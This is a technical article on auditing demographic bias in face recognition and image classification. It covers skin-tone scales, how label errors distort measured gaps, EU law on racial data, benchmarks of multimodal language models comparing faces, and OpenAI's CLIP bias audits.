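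An auditor who uses Fitzpatrick skin types to avoid racial categories may still be sorting people largely by race. Howard (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared Fitzpatrick types with controlled measurements of how light people's faces were. Measured lightness changed relatively little from one type to the next, and Fitzpatrick type was more closely related to self-reported race than to measured skin lightness.

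Newer scales give raters a palette of colours. *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias* (2024) tests two of them, the Monk scale and a new one based on calibrated skin measurements. Ratings on the new scale matched instrument measurements better, and the Monk scale was less accurate for people with lighter skin. But ratings still depended on the race of both the rater and the person rated. When people rated themselves, those who identified as white chose lighter shades than others with similar measured skin tones.

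Poor measurements can make race look like the cause of errors when it is not. Suppose a matcher's errors depend only on skin tone, but the auditor has only a noisy estimate of it. Race is correlated with actual skin tone, so it carries some of the information missing from the estimate. Howard showed with simulated results that a statistical model may then select race as the explanation.

Even a perfect skin tone scale would be a bad replacement for race or ancestry. Kärkkäinen and Joo note that race involves many features while skin colour is a single dimension, and that skin colour did little to separate East Asian from white people in their photographs. In NIST's tests, the Imperial algorithm made about 30 times as many false matches between Chinese men as between Polish men. If a skin tone scale put both groups in the same light category, the results would not show that gap. Anti-discrimination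 laws also protect people by race and ethnic origin, so an auditor who reports only skin tone may leave out the comparison that a court or regulator needs.

Skin type was enough for *Gender Shades*, which tested gender classifiers, but an audit of false matches needs more. *Measuring Hidden Bias within Face Recognition via Racial Phenotypes* (2021) offers one alternative by labelling skin type, hair, nose, eyes and lips separately for people in RFW and another face set. An auditor could use these labels to test which features are associated with errors. But an experienced annotator assigned them by looking at the photographs, so they still depend on human judgement.

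FHIBE records skin tone and ancestry. Across seven tasks that did not include face matching, Xiang and colleagues found much larger gaps between groups defined by skin tone and ancestry together than between groups defined by either alone. Dividing people into smaller groups would by itself account for some of the increase, but the researchers limited this effect by requiring at least ten people in each group and a strict test of statistical significance. When a test set has both labels, auditors should report results for both.

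### What label errors do to a gap

Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10 percent in group A and 2 percent in group B. The groups are the same size, and 15 percent of each, chosen at random, have the other group's label. The auditor would measure:

$$\text{Group A: }0.85\times10\%+0.15\times2\%=8.8\%$$

$$\text{Group B: }0.85\times2\%+0.15\times10\%=3.2\%$$

Random labeling errors make a performance gap look smaller than it is. Suppose two groups of equal size have true error rates of 10% and 2%, and 15% of the people in each group are labeled at random as members of the other. The measured gap is then 5.6 percentage points instead of 8, and the measured ratio is 2.75 instead of 5. In general, if a share *e* of each group is mislabeled this way, the measured gap is (1 − 2*e*) times the true one. Testing more people makes the estimate more precise but does not correct this error.

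Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If group A is only a tenth of the test set, the people wrongly labelled A outnumber those correctly labelled A. The measured rates become 5.1 and 2.2 percent, a gap of less than 3 points. Random label errors therefore hide gaps most when those gaps affect minorities.

Label errors compound in face matching because each impostor pair uses two labels. Suppose the false match rate is 100 in 100,000 within group A, 10 in 100,000 within group B and close to zero between the groups. If the groups are the same size and 15 percent of labels are wrong, only 72 percent of the pairs labelled as group A contain two people from group A. Most of the rest are pairs from different groups, which almost never produce a false match. The measured rate for group A therefore falls to about 72 in 100,000, and the ratio between the groups' rates falls from 10 to 7.6.

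Labeling errors that are not random can make a performance gap look larger than it is. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and a system's true error rates are 10 percent for group A and 2 percent for group B. Annotators put only people with typical features in group A, and mislabel 150 of its members as group B. If the system makes errors on only 2 percent of those 150, the error rate among the remaining 850 rises to 11.4 percent, while group B's stays at 2 percent. The measured gap is then 9.4 percentage points instead of 8. Khan and Fu's results suggest that test sets do sometimes exclude less typical members of a group.

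Wrong labels can also lead an auditor to blame the system for a gap that the labels created. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 photographs, 200 of them badly lit, and the system makes errors on 20 percent of the badly lit ones and 2.5 percent of the others. The true error rate is 6 percent in both groups. If annotators mistake poor light for dark skin and move 100 of group B's badly lit photographs to group A, the measured rates become 7.3 percent for group A and 4.4 percent for group B.

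An auditor can check whether wrong racial labels distort the measured performance gap by asking a sample of the people in the test set how they identify and comparing their answers with the labels. The auditor also needs the system's error rate among the mislabeled people, because the overall share of wrong labels does not show whether the measured gap is too small or too large. This check is usually impossible with photographs taken from the internet, because the auditor cannot contact the people in them.

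### When a model does the labelling

Assigning people to racial groups is harder with generated images, because the people in them do not exist. Researchers often use a classifier to label the faces when they test whether a generator produces a mix of races. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön describe a method for making groups of people in generated images more diverse. They measured its success with a classifier trained on FairFace.

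The audit reduced FairFace's seven racial categories to four. It combined East Asian and Southeast Asian, and dropped Middle Eastern and Latino because earlier studies had found that classifiers often confused them with other groups. These changes make the labels more consistent, but a generator that never drew a Middle Eastern or Latino person could still get a perfect score for balance if it drew the other four groups equally often.

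Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön checked the accuracy of three race classifiers. They asked two image generators for pictures such as three Black women together, and treated the requested race as the correct label. On 1,832 generated faces, FairFace matched the requested race 95.7 percent of the time, a CLIP classifier 95.3 percent and DeepFace 87.7 percent. The three classifiers also agreed closely with each other.

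This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a generator prompted for a Black woman will probably produce someone with features typical of its training images, and those faces are the easiest to classify. Khan and Fu's classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans and Icelanders, but not on Ethiopians or Filipinos. The generators in the 2026 study also use versions of CLIP to process the prompt, so CLIP may have influenced the look of the "Black" faces whose labels it was later used to confirm.

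The study's human raters provide a more independent check because they compared pairs of pictures without using the classifier's labels. In about 90 percent of judgements, they found the new method's pictures more diverse than those of the other methods. This supports the claim that the pictures became more varied, but it does not show that the racial labels were accurate or that leaving out two groups was justified.

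In the extreme case, the model being tested also supplies the labels. If CLIP assigned each person's race and an auditor then scored CLIP's racial classifications against those labels, its measured accuracy would be 100% for every group, even if some of the labels were wrong. Labeling with a different model helps only if the two models make different mistakes, and models trained on similar pictures often make the same ones. Auditors need to check a model's labels against how people report their own race, including people from groups the model tends to confuse.

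### What EU law allows

European Union law restricts the collection of those self-reports. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing data that reveal a person's racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. Xiang and colleagues designed FHIBE's consent forms to comply with the regulation.

The EU's AI Act created another exception for finding and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or policing. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, extended it to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use them. The processing must still be strictly necessary. A company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. It must also restrict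 access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended.

These conditions suit a company testing its own product, but they do not allow it to publish the racial labels as a test set for others. A public collection such as FHIBE therefore still needs consent or another legal basis. Independent researchers may be able to use the GDPR's separate exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and safeguards for the people concerned.

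The amendment also postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company may already use racial data to look for bias under these conditions, but the Act will not require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias until those dates.

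## Multimodal language models asked whether two photographs show the same person

A chat assistant asked whether two photographs show the same person is doing the same task as a commercial face matcher. The auditor knows the correct answer for each pair and can count false matches and false non-matches for each group, so the methods of a face recognition audit should work with few changes. Öztürk and colleagues, at Idiap, published the most complete audit of this kind in March 2026. Some of its results by group are less well supported than they appear, partly because of practices that NIST had already criticised in tests of ordinary matchers.

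### The Idiap benchmark

The benchmark covers nine multimodal language models that anyone can download and run. They are small by current standards, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Eight are general-purpose, and the ninth, FaceLLM-8B, had extra training on face analysis. For each pair, a model had to give a single number from 0 to 100 for how likely the two faces were to belong to the same person.

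The researchers drew 10,000 comparisons from IJB-C, each between two sets of pictures. A set can hold from one photograph to several hundred video frames. The model scored every picture in one set against every picture in the other, and the researchers averaged the scores. Comparing two sets of nine pictures, the median size, takes 81 questions. Testing one model took about 20 days on a high-end graphics processor. The other collection, RFW, supplied 24,000 pairs, with 3,000 genuine and 3,000 impostor pairs in each of four racial groups.

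The table gives equal error rates (EERs) for the eight models with usable scores. Random guessing would give an EER of 50 percent.

| Model | IJB-C, everyone | IJB-C, worst group | RFW, everyone | RFW, African subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 5.13% | White, 5.53% | 29.46% | 35.25% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.54% | White, 9.14% | 34.39% | 39.63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.43% | White, 11.07% | 34.98% | 40.85% |
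| Idefics3-8B | 11.21% | White, 11.90% | 35.08% | 41.95% |
| Valley2 | 16.17% | East Asian, 19.91% | 39.67% | 45.85% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.89% | African, 23.59% | 43.14% | 48.97% |
| Ovis1.5 | 30.89% | African, 32.71% | 49.18% | 52.83% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.69% | White, 35.78% | 50.35% | 53.32% |

White subjects had the highest EER in five of the eight models on IJB-C, which Öztürk and colleagues call the opposite of the usual pattern in face recognition. On RFW, African subjects had the highest EER in all eight. The researchers could compare men and women only on IJB-C, where women had the higher EER in seven models, usually by less than 3 percentage points.

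The gaps on IJB-C are small enough for chance to matter. FaceLLM-8B's EER was 5.5 percent for white subjects and 4.0 percent for South Asian subjects. The South Asian rate came from about 700 comparisons, so chance alone could move it by about 1.5 points in either direction. Agreement between five models is weaker evidence than it seems, because all five were tested on the same sample. If that sample happened to contain some unusually hard pairs of white subjects, most of the models would probably fail on them.

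### False matches at a shared threshold

The researchers calculated each group's EER at that group's own threshold. NIST warns against this, and the worked example with groups A and B showed that it can hide a tenfold gap in false matches. But they also published the largest difference *D* and the largest ratio *R* between the groups' false match rates (FMRs) at one shared threshold, the one they used for the overall EER. Those two numbers are enough to recover the lowest and highest group rates:

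$$x_{\min}=\frac{D}{R-1}\qquad x_{\max}=\frac{RD}{R-1}$$

For FaceLLM-8B on RFW, *D* is 0.478 and *R* is 4.76, so the lowest group FMR was about 13 percent and the highest about 60 percent. The table lists the lowest and highest group FMRs for four other models, calculated the same way.

| Model, on RFW | Group EERs, own thresholds | Group FMRs, shared threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B | 21% to 35% | 13% to 60% |
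| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% to 41% | 21% to 61% |
| Idefics3-8B | 29% to 42% | 27% to 67% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 24% to 40% | 8% to 25% |
| Ovis1.5 | 45% to 53% | roughly 70% to 85% |

FaceLLM-8B's EERs differ between groups by a factor of 1.7, but its false match rates differ by a factor of almost five. At that threshold, the model would accept three in five impostor pairs in one group and about one in eight in another.

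The published measures don't show which group had the 60 percent rate. African subjects had the highest EER, but they may not be the group with that rate, because groups with the same EER can have very different false match rates.

All four of the benchmark's fairness measures also leave out false non-matches. A threshold too strict for one group's scores gives that group few false matches but many false non-matches, so the group with an FMR of 13 percent may well have had more genuine pairs rejected than any other group.

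### Two benchmarks that disagree

*Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) tested 27 open models with yes-or-no questions on FaceRecBench, an earlier benchmark from the same institute. On LFW, a standard collection of face photographs from the web, the best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, answered correctly for 93.3 percent of pairs, compared with 99.8 percent for a conventional matcher. Larger models were not reliably better. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.3 percent, ten points below the 7-billion-parameter version.

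They then tested eight of the better models on RFW and reported accuracy for each group. All eight were most accurate on White subjects, and seven were least accurate on African subjects. Accuracy combines two kinds of error, so these figures don't show how often each kind occurred. With equal numbers of genuine and impostor pairs, an accuracy of 65 percent could mean an FMR of 10 percent and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 60 percent, or the reverse.

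African subjects mostly did worst on RFW in both benchmarks, but the group that did best differed. In the Idiap benchmark of 2026, Asian subjects had the lowest EER in seven of the eight models, including all five that FaceRecBench had also tested by group. The difference in method could explain this, because a yes-or-no answer applies one hidden threshold to everybody, and that threshold might happen to suit white faces. But for two of the shared models, the figures look as if two columns were swapped. The table shows 100 minus each EER, for comparison with accuracy.

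| | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, yes-or-no accuracy | 60.4 | 65.6 | 76.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, 100 minus EER | 60.4 | 75.6 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
| Idefics3-8B, yes-or-no accuracy | 60.8 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 66.4 |
| Idefics3-8B, 100 minus EER | 58.1 | 71.0 | 65.5 | 65.4 |

If the Asian and white figures in one of the studies were swapped, the two studies would agree to within three points in every group for both models. The other three shared models don't match as closely, but the swap would put their four groups in the same order in both studies.

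A copying error could have caused this. RFW lists its groups alphabetically as African, Asian, Caucasian, Indian. The columns in the 2026 table run African, Caucasian, East Asian, South Asian, so pasting RFW results under those headings would swap the Caucasian and East Asian results. This is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, and the different prompts remain a possible explanation. Öztürk and colleagues have published their code, so somebody could check. The African results would be the same either way, so they are the safest to quote from RFW.

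### How RFW chose its pairs

Wang and colleagues used cosine similarity to pick difficult pairs for RFW's standard test. They could have formed about 50 million impostor pairs from the people in the collection, but feared that good matchers would all score close to 100 percent. The genuine pairs they picked show people who look different in their two photographs, and the impostor pairs show strangers who look alike.

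An FMR of 60 percent on such pairs therefore doesn't mean that the model would accept 60 percent of ordinary strangers. The selection may also explain why two models had EERs above 50 percent for African subjects, which is worse than guessing. A model that only measures general resemblance would tend to give these impostor pairs higher scores than the genuine pairs.

Öztürk and colleagues give a different reason for the high error rates on RFW. They averaged scores over many pictures per person on IJB-C and only a few on RFW, so the RFW scores were noisier. That probably contributed, but FaceRecBench suggests the choice of pairs mattered too. It used single photographs throughout, and FaceLLM-8B's accuracy still fell from 90.7 percent on LFW to 66.9 percent on RFW.

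The selection could also have created part of the gap between groups if the African pairs were harder than the others. Wang and colleagues checked that differences in pose and age within the genuine pairs were similar across groups, but this doesn't show whether the impostor pairs were equally hard. The four commercial matchers they tested averaged 90.3 percent accuracy on white subjects and 81.9 percent on African subjects, a gap that either biased software or harder pairs could explain.

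For comparison, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel included a conventional matcher trained on synthetic faces. It did best on African subjects, with 88.3 percent accuracy compared with 84.3 percent for white subjects. The African pairs are therefore not harder for every system, so at least some of the gap in the multimodal models probably comes from the models themselves.

### Too few pairs for a strict threshold

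Öztürk and colleagues also report fairness measures on IJB-C at overall FMRs of 1 and 0.1 percent, closer to the settings an operator would choose. The sample is too small to support these measures. Only about 670 of the 10,000 comparisons are between two African subjects. Even if all of them were impostor pairs, an FMR of 0.1 percent would produce an average of 0.67 false matches, and many of them must be genuine pairs, which can't produce a false match. By the 3/*n* rule, finding no false matches in 670 impostor pairs would still be compatible with a true rate of 0.45 percent.

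The fairness scores at this setting are correspondingly erratic. Qwen2-VL-7B and Valley2 both have a Gini coefficient of 0.75. The benchmark's formula omits the correction for a small number of groups, so 0.75 is the highest possible value for four groups and means that only one of them had any false matches. But an overall FMR of 0.1 percent amounts to about five false matches among the sample's roughly 5,000 impostor pairs, so one more in a different group would have changed the score considerably.

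The impostor pairs in IJB-C are also easier to reject than NIST's. About half pair a man with a woman, and the researchers did not match people by age. Group rates on IJB-C therefore probably understate how often a model would confuse two women of the same age and origin.

Scoring pairs of single photographs would have given firmer results for the same computing time. A median-sized comparison takes 81 questions, which could instead score 81 separate pairs. To expect ten false matches in each group at an FMR of 0.1 percent, an auditor needs 10,000 impostor pairs per group. For four groups, that is 40,000 questions, fewer than 500 median-sized comparisons take. The pairs would have to come from many different people for the estimate to be reliable. Scores from single photographs would be noisier, but most uses of a chat assistant involve single photographs.

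### Weak models that look fair

Ovis1.5 had the best Gini coefficient on RFW, at 0.02, but its EER was 49 percent, which is close to guessing. At the shared threshold, it accepted between 70 and 85 percent of impostor pairs in every racial group, so it judged most of the lookalikes in the test to be the same person.

This follows from how the measures work. A model that gives every pair a random score will have about the same false match rate in every group at any threshold, so the ratio between groups will be close to 1 and the Gini coefficient close to 0. A model that can tell faces apart, but does so less well in some groups, can have false match rates that differ between groups. FaceLLM-8B, the most accurate model on RFW, had the worst Gini coefficient at the same setting, 0.29.

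The effect is milder on IJB-C. At an overall FMR of 10 percent, Qwen2-VL-2B had the lowest Gini coefficient by ethnicity and the highest EER of all eight models. FaceLLM-8B had the third lowest Gini coefficient. But when men and women were compared, FaceLLM-8B was both the most accurate model and the most even at its EER threshold, so a more accurate model can also be fairer.

Öztürk and colleagues point out the problem themselves. Howard and colleagues' method discards any algorithm that another one beats on both fairness and error. It would not remove Ovis1.5, because no other model has a better fairness score. With models this weak, an auditor also needs to set a minimum accuracy, and should not publish a fairness ranking for models that fall below it.

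### When the score is text

Unlike a face matcher, which computes its score, these models write theirs as text. The prompt allowed 101 numbers, but models tend to use only a few. The researchers dropped LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B because it used just two. It had also scored about 50 percent on every collection in FaceRecBench, as a model would if it gave nearly every pair the same answer.

A model that gives few distinct scores cannot reach many FMRs. If it gives 12 percent of impostor pairs its top score of 100, the only threshold that brings the FMR below 12 percent is one that rejects every pair. On RFW, three of the eight models could not reach an FMR of 10 percent. FaceLLM-8B has the same results there for FMRs of 1 and 0.1 percent, apparently because a single threshold was used for both. At that threshold it accepted only 1.4 percent of genuine pairs, so it would be useless as a face matcher.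 More models reached strict FMRs on IJB-C because averaging over many pictures produces intermediate scores, but this does not help someone who has only two photographs to compare.

Coarse scores also make the EER unreliable. Qwen2-VL-7B has a published EER of 34.4 percent on RFW, but at the threshold used for it, no group had an FMR above about 25 percent. If FMR and FNMR had been equal at that threshold, the FMR would have averaged 34.4 percent across the four groups, which are equal in size. No threshold can have made the two error rates equal, so the published figure is probably the average of two quite different rates. An FMR of about 18 percent and an FNMR of about 51 percent would give roughly that average.

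The researchers acknowledge that all of these results depend on one prompt. A different wording might shift the scores, perhaps more for some groups than for others. In *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition*, Estrada-Real, Alapatt and colleagues (2026) asked models how similar two faces were, not how likely they were to belong to the same person. Two brothers could score high on the first question and low on the second. An auditor who tried several wordings on the same pairs would learn how much of a gap between groups comes from the question rather than the model.

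One alternative is the "yes" share of the model's answer probabilities. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for checking what models state about images, calculates this share at the first word of the answer:

$$s=\frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

If a model comparing two faces gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" 0.30, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.30), or 0.667. For another pair, probabilities of 0.72 and 0.18 give a score of 0.80. The model's written answer would be "yes" for both pairs, but a threshold of 0.7 separates them. The method takes a single pass through the model and can produce far more distinct values than asking the model to write a number.

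However, if a model writes out its reasoning first, that reasoning may nearly determine whether it then answers "Yes" or "No", and most scores would cluster near 0 and 1. The auditor still has to set the threshold on impostor pairs.

Another option is to ignore the written answer and use only the model's image encoder. *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) uses each model's encoder to turn faces into vectors, then compares the vectors as a face matcher does. The best model accepted 96.8 percent of genuine pairs on LFW at an FMR of 1 percent. This method gives proper similarity scores, but it doesn't test the answers users see, and the language part of an assistant could add or remove a demographic gap.

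### Missing answers

A model sometimes gives no usable answer, and how the auditor counts those cases can change the size of a gap or remove it. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 genuine pairs from each of two groups. The model wrongly calls 50 pairs in each group different people, and it gives no answer for 50 pairs in group A and 200 in group B.

If the auditor drops the missing answers, the error rates for the two groups are 50 out of 950, or 5.3 percent, and 50 out of 800, or 6.3 percent. If the auditor counts them as errors, the rates are 100 and 250 out of 1,000, or 10 and 25 percent. The gap grows from 1 to 15 percentage points, although the model's behaviour is the same.

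Auditors also need to decide how to count missing answers on impostor pairs. The table adds 1,000 impostor pairs per group, with 50 false matches in each group and the same numbers of missing answers.

| Rule for a missing answer | Audit | FNMR, A | FNMR, B | FMR, A | FMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the pair out | Öztürk and colleagues | 5.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 6.3% |
| Count it as "no match" | NIST, UK police test | 10% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
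| Count it as wrong | Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* | 10% | 25% | 10% | 25% |

NIST's rule suits a lock or a border gate, which stays shut when the software fails, so a missing answer inconveniences the right person but still keeps the wrong one out. Counting every missing answer as wrong treats a refusal to compare photographs of two different people as a false match, which seems too harsh. Counting answers this way made no difference in Elobaid's face comparisons, where every model answered every time, but some models in the same study often failed to answer questions about voices.

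In the UK police test the software failed on only one photograph, so the rule hardly mattered there either. It could matter a lot in the Idiap benchmark. Öztürk and colleagues left out comparisons without a score, and the worst model had 2,800 of them on IJB-C, more than all the comparisons within the African, East Asian and South Asian groups combined. The group rates would change little if the missing scores were spread evenly, but if most of them came from one group, its published rate would describe only the pairs that were easy for the model to answer. The researchers don't report how many scores were missing in each group.

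Publishing that breakdown would let readers apply whichever rule fits their use. Audits should count refusals and unreadable replies separately, because a retry or a better parser may fix an unreadable reply, while a refusal may be company policy. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), a test of laboratory reasoning, counts them separately and scores both as zero. Of 1,490 requests, Gemini 3.6 Flash refused 106 and GLM 5.2 misformatted its reply to 181. Companies have more reason to make their assistants refuse questions about faces, so an audit of those assistants would need both counts for each demographic group.

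### Naming people and judging pairs

A model can also name a person from one photograph, and an audit of that task can resemble a face recognition audit but measure different errors. For *DemoBias*, Sufian, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 12,000 photographs of 240 public figures in 48 demographic groups. They fine-tuned three older models, LLaVA, BLIP-2 and PaliGemma, on 60 percent of the photographs and tested them on the rest. For each photograph, the model had to write a line giving the person's ethnicity, sex, age group and code name.

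The researchers scored each line by its similarity to the correct text. Most of the line is demographic description, so a model that names the wrong person of the right age, sex and ethnicity still gets most of the marks. Confusing people of similar age and origin is the most serious kind of confusion in face matching, yet a model could score well on a group while constantly mistaking its members for one another.

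*DemoBias* uses the existing name Fairness Discrepancy Rate for its summary measure, but calculates only the highest text score minus the lowest among the six combinations of age and sex within each ethnic group. LLaVA's scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.60 for Middle Eastern people and from 0.64 to 0.81 for South Asian people. By this measure, the model is more biased for South Asian people because their scores vary more, even though every South Asian subgroup scored higher than every Middle Eastern one. The test has no genuine or impostor pairs, so it can't measure FMR or FNMR for any group.

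Elobaid tested pairs of photographs on three small open models and a commercial one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini answered correctly for 90.0 percent of pairs overall, 94.5 percent for both Black women and white men, and 80.1 percent for Asian women. With 120 pairs per group, this 14-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy was lowest for Asian women in one of the open models and for Indian women in the other two.

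That result may have the same cause as the high false match rates that NIST found for people born in East Asia, but accuracy doesn't show whether Gemini accepted strangers or rejected genuine pairs. The prompt asked for a score from 0 to 1 as well as a true-or-false answer, so measuring each error separately at different thresholds should have been possible. But 120 pairs would be too few to measure the FMR at a strict threshold. If all of them were impostor pairs and none produced a false match, the true FMR could still be 2.5 percent.

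### Larger and newer models

In August 2026, Estrada-Real and colleagues published results for four open models newer than those in the Idiap benchmark, with 8 to 31 billion parameters, on 200,000 pairs from LFW. Gemma4-31B had an EER of 1.3 percent, compared with 5.6 percent for the best of three dedicated matchers, which would make the general-purpose model the better one.

That comparison is probably unfair to the matchers. AdaFace, one of the three, rejected 6.05 percent of genuine pairs at an FMR of 0.1 percent and 6.13 percent at 0.01 percent. Such a small increase suggests that about 6 percent of genuine pairs failed for a reason other than the stricter threshold, such as a badly cropped face. The matchers received cropped faces, while the multimodal models received whole pictures. In FaceRecBench, a conventional matcher had misclassified only 0.2 percent of LFW pairs.

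Gemma4-31B also lost its advantage at strict settings, with an FNMR of 6.9 percent at an FMR of 0.1 percent and 21.4 percent at an FMR of 0.01 percent. Like the other three models, it gave scores mostly in steps of 0.05, which left few thresholds to choose from among the highest-scoring impostors. Combining two models' scores gave finer steps and reduced the EER to as little as 1.2 percent, but did not lower the FNMR at the strictest setting. An auditor using the combined scores also could not tell which model a demographic gap came from.

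Estrada-Real and colleagues report no results by group, and LFW would be a poor dataset for comparing groups. According to Wang and colleagues, 70 percent of its faces are white and 3 percent are Indian. At an FMR of 0.01 percent, the 100,000 impostor pairs produce about ten false matches, too few to break down by group.

The people in RFW are celebrities, and a large multimodal model may have seen many of them with their names in its training data. Unlike an ordinary matcher, it could then answer correctly by recognising a film star in both pictures, without comparing the faces closely. Results for a group with more internationally famous members would overstate the model's accuracy on ordinary people in that group. Photographs of private individuals who gave consent, like those in FHIBE, would reduce this problem.

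No published audit appears to report false matches and false non-matches by group for the leading commercial models of 2026. One reason is that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel could not send photographs from the standard face collections to commercial services under the collections' licences. The evidence on demographic gaps in this task therefore comes from small open models, apart from one accuracy test of Gemini 2.5 Flash. This evidence is a poor basis for predicting in which groups a current assistant would confuse people, or how often.

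## CLIP sorting photographs of people into categories

CLIP sorts photographs of people into categories by comparing each photograph with a list of captions, one for each category, and choosing the caption that fits best. Unlike face recognition, this doesn't involve comparing two faces, and there is often no threshold. An auditor who knows the right labels can still count errors for each group, but the counts depend on the list of captions, which anyone who uses the model can rewrite.

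### How captions replace training

OpenAI trained CLIP on images and text from the internet. The model learned to match each image to its caption in batches of 32,768 pairs. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, uses this ability to sort photographs into categories. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the categories. Users can type in any category, whereas an ordinary classifier can return only the categories it was trained on. The paper gives the example of identifying shoplifters in department store photographs.

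Caption wording affects the results. "Crane," for example, could mean a bird or a machine. On ImageNet, a standard collection of object photographs, using captions such as "A photo of a crane" instead of single words such as "crane" raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging 80 different wordings added another 3.5. In many languages, the word for "nurse" or "doctor" is masculine or feminine. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (2025) tested four multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages and found that grammatical gender was one factor in the bias it measured.

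The list of categories can matter even more. OpenAI's researchers had CLIP choose a caption for each of 515 surveillance camera images from at least six options, and it was right 91.8 percent of the time. When they added a caption that was nearly right, such as one describing the same car park with a car of a different colour, accuracy fell to 51.1 percent.

A photograph gets the label *k* only if its score for that caption beats its score for every other caption:

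$$s_k>\max_{j\neq k}s_j$$

The best score among the other captions therefore acts as a threshold that varies from photograph to photograph. Suppose a photograph of a man and a photograph of a boy both score 0.22 for "criminal". The man's photograph scores 0.23 for "man", so CLIP doesn't label him a criminal. The boy's photograph scores only 0.21 for "man", so CLIP labels him a criminal. If the user adds the caption "child" and the boy's photograph scores 0.25 for it, CLIP no longer labels him a criminal, although his score for "criminal" hasn't changed.

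### OpenAI's 2021 audit

*Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI's test of CLIP on 10,000 faces from FairFace. The list of categories started with 14 captions, one for men and one for women in each of FairFace's seven racial groups. The researchers added three crime-related categories ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person") and four non-human ones ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan"). The table gives the share of each group that CLIP put in these added categories.

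| Group | Crime-related | Non-human |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

The photographs all show people, so any non-human label, such as gorilla, is a mistake. This makes the non-human column a true error rate, comparable to a false match rate. Black people had by far the highest rate, with a margin of error running from 12.6 to 16.4 percent, so chance can't explain the gap.

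The crime-related column is harder to interpret because the differences between groups have two possible causes. Nobody can tell from a face that someone is a thief, so the label is unjustified for everyone, but CLIP may associate some groups with crime more strongly than others. Alternatively, the caption for a group's own race may fit its faces poorly, which makes "criminal" more likely to score highest. This second cause may help explain why white people had the highest rate, since CLIP recognised only 58.3 percent of white faces as white in a separate test in the same research. The published percentages aren't enough to separate the two causes, but an auditor could do so by comparing the groups' raw scores for "criminal" or by replacing the 14 racial captions with "person".

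CLIP put people under 20 in the crime-related and non-human categories most often, so the researchers added the caption "child" and ran the test again. The next table, from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gives the share of each age group that CLIP put in either category.

| Age | Original list | With "child" added |
|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | 35.0% | 4.3% |
| 10–19 | 29.5% | 14.7% |
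| 20–29 | 16.3% | 15.0% |
| 30–39 | 13.9% | 13.4% |
| 40–49 | 18.5% | 18.2% |
| 50–59 | 19.1% | 18.6% |
| 60–69 | 16.2% | 15.5% |
| Over 70 | 10.4% | 9.4% |

With the same model and photographs, adding one word moved children aged 3 to 9 from the highest rate in the table to the lowest.

The researchers also labelled official photographs of members of the US Congress. This time they kept every label whose probability passed a cut-off, so one photograph could have several labels. With a list of 300 occupations and a cut-off of 4 percent, the most common labels for both sexes were "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5 percent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

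They then used a second list, containing labels that commercial image services had returned for the same photographs. CLIP gave "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. It gave only four occupations more often to women: "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". At the lower cut-off, "executive" appeared for both sexes, and the labels most typical of men became "suit" and "tie". As in the UK police test, the bias an auditor found would have depended on the cut-off.

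### Where the parallel with a threshold ends

The strictness of a probability cut-off, unlike that of a face matcher's threshold, depends on the number of labels in the list. With 300 occupations, the average probability is 0.33 percent, so a cut-off of 0.5 percent is one and a half times the average. With 50 occupations, the average would be 2 percent, and the same cut-off would let in many labels with below-average probabilities.

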